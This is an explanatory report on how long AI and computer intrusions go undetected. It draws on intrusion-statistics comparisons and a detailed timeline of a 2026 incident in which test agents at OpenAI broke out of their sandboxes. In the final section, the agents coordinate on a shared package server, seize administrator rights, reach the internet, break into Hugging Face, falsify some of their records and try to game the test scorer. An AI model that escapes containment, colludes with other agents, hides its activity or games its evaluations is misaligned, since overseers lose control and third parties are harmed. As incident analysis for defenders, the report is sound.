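# Detection delay and intruder dwell time in fast AI incidents

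## What is detection latency, and why might it matter more than slow diplomacy?

Detection latency is the time between the start of an incident and the moment someone able to act on it knows it is under way. Computer security teams have tracked it for years, mostly for break-ins to company networks. It also matters when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the incident, for instance by going beyond the task its developer set and operating other people's computers. Such incidents took place in 2026, and in September of that year the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about them.

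Much of the discussion about such emergencies concerns who calls whom and how quickly governments can agree on a response. A competing view is that late discovery, more than slow diplomacy, determines how quickly an incident ends. In its strongest form, the argument is that governments can't use a hotline or begin an emergency consultation until somebody knows there is something to discuss. If discovery takes weeks, the hours saved by a better hotline are wasted because the incident has already run for weeks.

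Nobody can report an incident before someone notices it, which is close to a truism. The further claim that discovery usually takes much longer than everything that follows it could turn out to be false.

### Intrusions, alerts, agents and sandboxes

A network intrusion is a break-in to a group of connected computers. Typically the intruder steals a password or exploits a flaw in a program that faces the internet, gets into one machine, and then tries to reach others that hold something valuable. The people who use those machines see little of this, because an intruder with a valid password looks much like the employee who owns it, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

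Defenders rely instead on telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, such as who logged in and from where, which programs started, and which outside addresses a machine contacted. A large organisation collects more telemetry than people can read, so software compares the records with fixed rules or past patterns and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Many alerts are false positives, set off by harmless activity such as an employee logging in from a hotel abroad. Sorting the alerts that need action from the rest is called triage. A record of an intrusion can therefore sit in a database, or an alert in a queue, for days before anyone understands it.

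An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a task over many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that they mean to keep separate from other systems. There they can test, for example, whether a model can break into a practice target, without putting a real one at risk. But if they overlook even one network route when setting up the sandbox, an agent may be able to reach the internet, and the records it leaves while attacking a real system may look very much like those of a test going to plan.

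### The stages of an incident and the sum of delays

An incident passes through seven moments, with six intervals between them.

| Moment | What happens | Interval ending here |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The incident begins; investigators usually establish the time afterwards, from logs | (the clock starts) |
| First signal | The earliest alert or log entry that points to the incident appears, whether or not anyone understands it | d₁ |
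| Recognition | Responders understand what the signals mean and how serious they are | d₂ |
| Attribution | Investigators establish who or what caused the incident | d₃ |
| Notification | Someone tells victims, regulators or other governments | d₄ |
| Decision | The people in charge choose what to do | d₅ |
| Containment | Responders stop the activity from continuing or spreading | d₆ |

If each step waits for the one before it, the total delay is

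T = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆

and detection latency is roughly d₁ + d₂. It is only roughly that because responders sometimes know that something is wrong well before they grasp how bad it is. Detection latency ends at the earlier of those two moments and recognition comes at the later one. In a confused incident they can lie days apart.

Two measures from the security industry cover this first part of the sum. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects the intrusion, so it corresponds to d₁ + d₂ for a break-in. Publishers usually report it as a median. Mean time to detect is an average, and organisations compute it in different ways. Some measure until software raises an alert, which captures little more than d₁, while others measure until an analyst confirms the incident. A team with a mean time to detect of four minutes by the first definition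 may still take a week to understand an incident. Neither measure covers attribution, notification, the decision or containment.

Suppose that an incident is recognised 14 days after onset, the recent industry median for dwell time in ordinary intrusions, and that everything afterwards takes two days, including 24 hours of consultation between governments. The total is 384 hours. A hotline that cuts the consultation to one hour saves 23 hours, or 6 per cent of the total, while halving the time to recognition saves 168 hours, or 44 per cent. If recognition instead takes one hour, the total falls to 49 hours, and the same hotline saves 47 per cent of it. Whether late discovery matters more than slow diplomacy therefore depends on the ratio between the time before recognition and the time after it, which can differ greatly from one kind of incident to another.

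Real incidents also depart from this sequence. A company that finds its own agent misbehaving can switch it off at once and work out the cause later, so attribution and notification add nothing to the time until containment. Diplomacy adds no delay when one firm can stop the incident alone, but it does when the activity has spread to machines in another country or when a government has to order something that a company will not do by itself.

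Hours are also a poor measure of damage. Suppose damage grows from D₀ at a steady percentage rate r until containment at time T, when it reaches D₀·e^(rT). Saving h hours then divides the final damage by e^(rh), whichever stage the hours come from. On this model, cutting an hour from discovery reduces damage as much as cutting an hour from diplomacy, and discovery matters more only because it offers more hours to save. If an incident instead does nearly all its damage in the first few minutes, faster discovery and faster diplomacy both come too late, and only prevention or an automatic cut-off would have helped.

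One reason to give discovery extra weight is that the intervals are not independent. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The report covers loss of control, meaning situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In the sum, a long d₁ + d₂ also lengthens d₆, and in the worst case d₆ never ends. The warning is a judgement about future systems, and nobody has measured the effect.

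Detection latency also depends on whose knowledge counts. The victim of a break-in may notice it on the first day without knowing that an AI agent is responsible, while the agent's developer, who could stop it, learns of it a week later. The victim's latency is then one day and the developer's is eight. If the developer finds out through a message from the victim, faster communication would have shortened the developer's detection latency, so late detection and slow diplomacy are not entirely separate problems.

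### Intrusion data as a stand-in

Serious AI incidents are few and recent, and no one has a long record of how quickly they are detected. For computer intrusions, security firms have measured the days between break-in and discovery for more than a decade, which is the longest measured record of hidden activity in computer systems. This record is relevant to AI incidents because an AI agent that gets onto other people's computers leaves traces in the same kinds of logs, and the same overworked teams have to read them.

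Intrusion data is an imperfect guide to how long AI incidents go undetected. An intruder is hostile and tries to stay hidden, whereas an AI incident may involve no hostile party. In an interview for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Intrusion data fits the deliberate attacks fairly well, because a person is still behind them. Accidents might be discovered sooner or later than intrusions. An agent that isn't trying to hide should be easier to see, but the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. An accident can also go unnoticed without concealment, because security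 software looks for signs of criminal activity, such as known malware, and an agent using passwords that its developer gave it may show none.

An AI incident may also begin inside the developer's own systems. An ordinary intruder has to cross a boundary that many security tools monitor, but an agent in a developer's data centre starts on the inside, with permission to be there. Unlike a bank or a hospital, the developer can record everything the agent does and often the reasoning the model writes down along the way, but few others can observe the agent. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently depends on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little checking by independent evaluators, and that models may behave differently under test than in use. Models that anyone can download are harder to monitor, because people can run and modify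 them where no developer is watching. Somani and colleagues also regard firewalls and other standard security tools as essential but possibly insufficient against a loss of control.

AI agents can also work faster than a human intruder, who sleeps, makes typing errors and handles a few machines at a time. Agents run day and night, and an operator can start hundreds of copies at once. An AI incident could therefore involve far more activity in fourteen unnoticed days than a human intrusion would. But so much activity also leaves more traces and may trigger an alarm sooner. Dwell times from ordinary intrusions are evidence of how slowly organisations notice things that nobody points out to them, but they are a weak guide to how many days a fast AI incident would last.

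### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", a term it said the two leaders had agreed to use in place of AI. The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also includes the channel and the dialogue but uses the term "artificial intelligence". The arrangement grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic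 and trade consultations.

InfoCom's Greek report on the announcement, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House had given no starting date and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

By November the channel was still a plan. A week before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and described the direct line for serious incidents as something the dialogue would create. On 17 November *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), from the small financial news site EconoTimes, noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel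 or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, dated the next session of the AI dialogue to the 27th of the month. It is unclear whether that session took place.

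Contacts between the two armed forces were further along. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on unsafe military encounters met in Shanghai later in the month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because officials within the US administration disagreed. Setting up a channel through this kind of diplomacy takes months, whereas a finished channel would need hours to carry a warning. Only those hours belong in the sum above, and nobody can measure them without a working channel.

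Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. This order supports the argument about late discovery, because the warning starts with the company, which can't report an incident until it notices it. If that takes two weeks, the warning will reach both governments at least two weeks late.

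The choice of threshold also affects the delay. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. A hospital outage is obvious, so detection would be quick under Chan's threshold, but the warning would come after the harm. Triolo's threshold could produce a warning before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody has noticed the access, which tends to take a long time. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds at companies either for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

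A fast channel between governments would have a benefit that adding up the delays doesn't capture. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems may take it for a deliberate attack by the other state and prepare to respond. The danger then lasts from when the government notices the agent until it establishes who is responsible. A phone call could shorten that period from days to minutes, even if the agent had been in the network for a month before anyone saw it. Sisson told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

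## How long do intruders stay undetected in ordinary networks, and how reliable are the figures?

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. Since 2010, it has published an annual report, M-Trends, with statistics on the break-ins that organisations hire it to investigate. Mandiant's staff count dwell time from the date the intruder first got in, which they work out from logs and leftover files.

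### Fifteen years of M-Trends

The newest edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The global median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, so in about half of the cases the intruder went unnoticed for at least two weeks.

Mandiant attributes the rise largely to two kinds of intruder, each with a median dwell time of 122 days. Cyber espionage groups want to read a victim's data for as long as possible and take care not to disturb anything. Many hide on routers and other network-edge devices, which can't run the usual security software. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that maintains an intruder's access to such devices, lasted 393 days on average.

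The other long-staying intruders are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for their government. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), they mostly did the jobs they were hired for, though several stole data and threatened to publish it after the employer dismissed them. Security software has little to detect when someone uses a company account for ordinary work.

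The table gives the median dwell time in days for each year since 2011. It also separates breaches that victims discovered themselves from those they heard about from someone else, including the attackers. The figures up to 2024 come from the 2025 edition, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) supplies the separate medians for 2025.

| Year | All cases | Victim discovered it | Someone else told the victim | Share that victims discovered |
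|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
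| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | about 9 | 25 | 52% |

Nearly all of the fall in median dwell time happened before 2021, and the median has since stayed within an 11-day range. Mandiant called the 2024 rise the first since the series began, although its own table shows a two-day rise from 2016 to 2017.

Detection times also vary widely around the median. In 2024, 45 per cent of intrusions were discovered within a week and 37 per cent took more than a month. Only 18 per cent took between 8 and 30 days, the range that contains the median, so fairly few intrusions were close to the median length. In 2018, 15 per cent were discovered within a week and 32 per cent lasted more than six months, compared with 13 per cent lasting that long in 2024. The main change in 2025 was that more intrusions were discovered between one week and six months, and slightly fewer in the first week.

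### Who notices first

Organisations discovered the breach themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, for instance when software raised an alert or an employee saw something odd. In 34 per cent, an outside party such as the police or a security company told them. In the other 14 per cent, the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom note.

The length of an intrusion varies with who reveals it. In 2024 the median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim, 10 when the victim discovered the breach and 26 when an outside party did. If a victim finds an intrusion on its third day, no outsider gets the chance to report it. Outsiders are left with the cases the victim has missed, so their higher median doesn't show that they are slow. They also tend to see only the consequences of a break-in, such as stolen records for sale, which may appear long after the theft.

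Help Net Security compares a median dwell time of 25 days in 2025 with 11 days in 2024 for intrusions that victims learned about from outsiders. The 2024 figure includes breaches that the attackers themselves announced, and without those the median was 26 days. The median therefore barely changed if the 2025 figure also excludes such breaches.

The share of breaches that victims find themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, takes this as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their own networks (Kutscher, 2026). They may well have improved since 2024, but the share was 62 per cent in 2017 and 37 per cent in 2022, so it has moved this much before without a steady trend.

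### IBM's much longer figure

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, produced with the research firm Ponemon Institute, gives a far longer delay. In the 2026 edition, the average breach took 183 days to identify and another 64 to contain, a total of 247, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The time to identify is thirteen times Mandiant's median.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of average. IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can pull far above the median. Mandiant's published distribution for 2024 sorts cases into six bands, such as 8 to 30 days or one to five years. Even if every intrusion had ended on the first day of its band, the mean would have been more than 50 days, compared with a median of 11. If the cases were spread evenly within each band, the mean would have been about 130 days. The two publishers' figures may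 therefore be much closer when measured in the same way.

The Mandiant and IBM figures also come from different kinds of evidence and cover different events. Mandiant's investigators reconstruct dates from the traces on a victim's machines. IBM relies on interviews and surveys, and the people answering may not know or remember exactly when a breach began. IBM's sample was 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). IBM studies breaches of data, whereas Mandiant includes any targeted intrusion it investigated, even without evidence of data theft. In 2024 Mandiant found such evidence in only 37 per cent of cases.

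IBM's series has also fallen much less. According to GIXtools, quoting IBM's 2025 edition, the time to identify and contain a breach peaked at 287 days in 2021 and fell to a nine-year low of 241 in 2025. The newest figure is six days above that low, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Since 2021 IBM's figure has fallen by 14 per cent and Mandiant's median by a third. This difference could arise if ordinary intrusions were being found sooner while a minority of long ones barely changed, but it could also come from differences between the samples.

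One advantage of IBM's survey is that it covers both discovery and response, so the two can be compared. Identification takes up 74 per cent of the 247 days it reports. In an ordinary data breach, discovery therefore takes about three times as long as containment, but containment still takes about two months.

Two other annual reports that security teams often quote, Sophos's Active Adversary report and Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, use different samples from Mandiant's. Sophos combines break-ins that it investigated afterwards with those at customers whose networks it monitors around the clock, so its median depends partly on how many of each it includes. Verizon pools incidents from many contributing organisations, which record them in different ways. Neither report can be used to confirm or refute Mandiant's 14 days without adjusting for these differences.

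### How fast attackers move

Other measurements cover what attackers manage to do before anyone notices them, and these intervals have become very short.

Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's arrival on a first machine and the move to another machine in the same network. The security company CrowdStrike publishes the best-known figure. *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches* gives the average from CrowdStrike's 2026 edition as 29 minutes and calls this a 65 per cent reduction from the previous year. FIR Risk Advisory's *E56* (2025) gives the earlier average as 48 minutes. Going from 48 minutes to 29 cuts the time by 40 per cent and increases the speed by about 65 per cent, so the 65 per cent figure is probably the increase in speed. Both averages are under an hour.

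Mandiant measures how quickly access changes hands when one criminal group passes it to another. The first group infects as many machines as it can, often through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates. The second uses that access for something more damaging, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. The median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

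The first group used to advertise its access on underground markets and wait for a buyer. Now it often works with a partner from the start and installs the partner's malware during the original infection. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the process is often automated. In those cases, the 22 seconds are roughly the time a script needs to fetch a second program, and no human attacker has to act.

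Defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds before the damage starts. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group then destroyed backups and launched a ransomware attack. Mandiant found hand-offs in only 9 per cent of its investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022. Security teams could once leave a minor alert, such as a fake browser update on one laptop, until the afternoon. Because hand-offs can now happen so quickly, Mandiant advises treating such infections as urgent, which is difficult for a team that gets hundreds of similar alerts and finds most of them harmless.

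Attackers have also gained time before the break-in. Google's analysts measure the average delay between a patch's release and the first attacks on the software flaw it fixes. Help Net Security gives this as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. The negative numbers mean that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. Installing every patch on the day of its release can't block those attacks, so an organisation has to rely on noticing the intruder afterwards.

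Dwell time is better judged against how long an intruder needs to reach their objectives. Mandiant's red teams, which break into clients' networks with permission to test their defences, take five to seven days on average to do this, according to Google Cloud (2024). The median dwell time in the same period was 10 days. If criminals and spies work at a similar pace, many of them reach their objectives before anyone notices, and cutting the median by a day or two would not stop them.

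| Publisher | Interval | Newest figure | Average used | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Break-in to discovery | 14 days | Median | Intrusions it investigated in 2025 |
| IBM | Breach to identification | 183 days | Mean | 602 breached organisations |
| IBM | Identification to containment | 64 days | Mean | The same 602 organisations |
| CrowdStrike | First machine to another machine | 29 minutes | Mean | Intrusions it tracked |
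| Mandiant | First group's access to second group's access | 22 seconds | Median | The 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations with a hand-off |

### Intrusions missing from the data

Published dwell times, including those in M-Trends, cover only intrusions that someone eventually discovered or that the intruder chose to announce. The longest stays are the most likely to be missing, because an intruder who leaves after a year without being seen never enters the statistics.

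Because the median leaves out intrusions that are never detected, it can rise when detection improves. Suppose that ten organisations suffer an intrusion. Five notice after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, and the other five never notice, so the median of the known cases is 4 days. A better scanning tool then reveals the other five intrusions after 60, 90, 120, 150 and 200 days. The median rises to 33 days, although defenders have now found twice as many intrusions. This could explain some of the rise in 2025, if investigators got better at finding spies on routers that they previously overlooked.

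The dwell time of a known intrusion may be underestimated, because investigators can trace an intruder back only as far as the surviving records go. If the earliest traces are missing, the intrusion appears to begin later than it did. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so when an intruder is found after 393 days, the traces of the original break-in may have disappeared ten months before the discovery. In 34 per cent of its 2024 cases, Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in, which it regards as a sign of poor logging and detection.

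Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample of victims. SecurityWeek (2024) cautioned that the statistics in an earlier edition reflect the firm's own cases and are not complete or accurate worldwide. A company that catches an intruder within an hour and resets one password has no reason to hire outside investigators, so many of the quickest discoveries are missing. Small firms that can't afford investigators are missing too, however long their intruders stayed. Omitting the quick discoveries makes the published median too long, undiscovered intrusions and lost logs make it too short, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

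Chance may also explain changes of only a few days. Mandiant gives its sample size in hours of work, but its published percentages for 2024 fit a total of 443 investigations almost exactly, 92 of them involving ransomware. If those 443 were a random sample of a much larger number of intrusions, the 95 per cent margin of error around the median of 11 days would run from about 8 days to the middle or upper teens. If the 2025 sample was of similar size, a rise from 11 to 14 days could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 146 days in 2015 is far too large to be explained that way.

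### Publishers with something to sell

All these companies sell security products or services. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that attacks are accelerating, recommends AI and automation as a defence, and ends with links to IBM's security products. Palo Alto Networks, another response firm, announced its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) with a headline claiming that attacks are now four times faster, and urged security teams to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed".

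This interest doesn't push the dwell-time figures in one direction, because a vendor can present a falling number as proof that detection tools work and a rising one as a reason to buy more of them. When the median fell to 10 days in 2023, Google Cloud called it a big win for defenders but said they couldn't let up. The bias is more likely to affect which numbers a vendor highlights and how it explains them.

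In IBM's figures, organisations that contained a breach in under 200 days had average costs of 4.32 million dollars, compared with 5.65 million for those that took longer. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to how fast the organisation found and closed the breach. But an intrusion that reaches dozens of systems both takes longer to clean up and costs more, so faster detection might save much less than the 1.33 million dollar difference.

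A similar problem affects the case for automation. In IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), organisations without security automation took 236 days to identify a breach, and those with extensive automation took 175. The automated group may also have larger budgets and more staff. It took 81 days to contain a breach after identifying it, six days longer than the group without automation, although IBM presents the comparison as evidence that organisations respond more slowly without automation.

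### Ransomware and the mix of cases

A ransomware gang has to tell its victim about the attack to get paid. Dwell time therefore depends mainly on when the attackers are ready, and the victim may have detected nothing. In 2024 the median dwell time for ransomware was 6 days. The attackers told the victim in 49 per cent of these cases, compared with 5 per cent of all others.

When victims discovered a ransomware intrusion themselves, the median dwell time was surprisingly long, at 29 days. Gangs that strike within a week do so before the victim discovers them, so the intrusions left for victims to discover are those where the gang waited. The figure is based on only about 28 cases, so it deserves little weight on its own.

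An increase in ransomware can lower the overall median even if nobody gets better at detection. In the earlier example of ten intrusions, the five fast cases lasted 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days and the five slow ones lasted 60, 90, 120, 150 and 200. The median was 33 days, halfway between 6 and 60. If fast intrusions become twice as common, each fast case appears twice in the list, and the median becomes the eighth of fifteen cases, which is 5 days. It falls by 28 days even though every kind of intrusion takes as long to detect as before. The mean falls less, from 64 days to 44.

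In the real figures, the median fell from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023, probably because ransomware made up a larger share of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024). Google Cloud also named ransomware among the causes. In 2024, victims learned of 56.5 per cent of ransomware intrusions within a week, and of 42.2 per cent of the rest. The two groups overlap far more than those in the invented example, so a change in their proportions moves the median much less. Ransomware made up 23 per cent of cases in 2023. Even a rise from zero to that share would explain only part of the six-day fall, if ransomware and other intrusions then lasted about as long as they did in 2024.

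The same calculation applies to the recent rise. Ransomware fell from 21 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025. Reweighting the 2024 cases to match the 2025 share lowers the proportion discovered within a week from 45.1 to 44.1 per cent and lengthens the median by about a day. That leaves about two of the three extra days to be explained by chance and by changes among the other intruders. Espionage groups, for instance, rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant encountered. More espionage lengthens the median, just as more ransomware shortens it, even if security teams are no better or worse at their work.

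### Findings that hold up

Ransomware alone cannot explain the fall in the median since 2015. Without any ransomware cases, the 2024 median would still lie between 8 and 30 days, because victims learned of 42 per cent of the other intrusions within a week and 60 per cent within a month. Even 30 days would be about a fifth of the 146 days recorded for 2015. For breaches that victims discovered themselves, which exclude those that a ransom note revealed, the median fell from 56 days in 2015 to about 9 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to changes in Mandiant's clientele, or to spies who have learned to avoid ever being discovered. But it would take a very large number of undiscovered intrusions to bring the median back to 146 days.

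Quiet intrusions also go undetected far longer than loud ones. The median was 6 days for ransomware in 2024 and 122 days for espionage in 2025, a twentyfold difference. The mix effect can't explain this difference, because each figure covers only one kind of intrusion. The true difference is probably larger, because the figures omit the best-hidden spies. An AI agent that copies data or uses someone else's computers without breaking anything could also go unnoticed for months.

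In Mandiant's data, at least 38 per cent of victims each year since 2011 learned of the breach from someone else, including the attackers themselves. Excluding cases where the attackers announced the breach, the share was 43 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2025. The sample may overstate the role of outsiders, because a company that hears of a breach from the police has good reason to hire investigators, whereas one that finds an intruder itself may feel able to manage alone. But even if victims told by an outside party were twice as likely to hire Mandiant as the others, outsiders would still have been the first to notice about a fifth of breaches in 2025.

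## How long did the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face go unrecognised?

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people upload and download. On 13 July 2026 its staff cut off an intruder, less than two and a half days after the company's data began to leak. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the public internet. OpenAI learned the next day that they had broken into Hugging Face. Its staff had seen related behaviour in May and June and had not stopped it.

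Most of the exact times come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face's account comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a short statement published on 16 July, and its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline published on 27 July. All times are in UTC.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside check on part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did. This was so much text that they had to use AI tools to read most of it. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own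 investigation, so their report can't confirm when OpenAI's alerts fired or what its staff decided. The main source for that is OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking to learn the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from a package server running Artifactory inside OpenAI's research network.

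Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were given one of those 198 tended to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same package server and could leave messages on it for each other. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

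No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They worked out that it might hold material related to their test. OpenAI and Hugging Face both think the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the activity came from an internal research model OpenAI trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

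The agents falsified some of their own records, but this does not explain why OpenAI noticed so late. None of the manipulation OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors use, and it found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

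### Warning signs from May to early July

The earliest trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the package server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and over the following weeks the notes grew into a message board. The agents could do all this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared password for the server.

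By 26 May agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. This was about 46 days before the first data leaked from Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't mention any response to what the team saw.

In the next, more serious episode, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package server at 20:15 on 26 June. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found agents using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

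That decision is the incident's clearest case of people having the facts and misjudging them. The alert fired within about a day of the break-in, and the responders correctly identified its source and the method but underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning in its report. The hacking may have looked unremarkable to them because it happened during a hacking test.

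The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. They were discovered because the volume of activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders restoring it on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other changes. The responders opened a security incident at 19:50, almost exactly nine days after the agents had gained control. The first signal had come about one day after the agents gained control, and recognition took about eight more.

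Staff had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they began treating the problem as a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared password from new work and, the same day, told the maker of Artifactory about the flaw. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI had repaired the server without recognising that groups of agents were cooperating to get around the company's restrictions. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

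It is unclear how much a different decision on 27 June would have changed. OpenAI in effect interrupted the tests in early July, and the agents found a new way out within about a day of their return. Stopping one run a week earlier might have achieved just as little. But while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, OpenAI was training the agents that would restart the board in July. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for things they weren't supposed to use, and the training rewarded them when this worked. Recognising the problem in May or June could therefore have changed the model itself, which closing a single server flaw could not do.

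OpenAI concedes in its report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its investigation also missed some of the activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from September. The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test the company's defences. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a stolen credential on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further.

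Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack. Neither he nor the other researchers who reviewed his evidence found that the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems in May, so Hugging Face would have had less to notice than OpenAI did. Still, the probing went unrecognised for about four months, until someone outside both companies identified it.

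### From the public internet to the alert

The table lists the main events of the incident and who knew about them at the time. The last action on 13 July comes from the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the other exact times come from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody |
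| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over the server | Nobody until the next day |
| 27 June | An alert fires; on-call staff advise against stopping the test | Responders at OpenAI |
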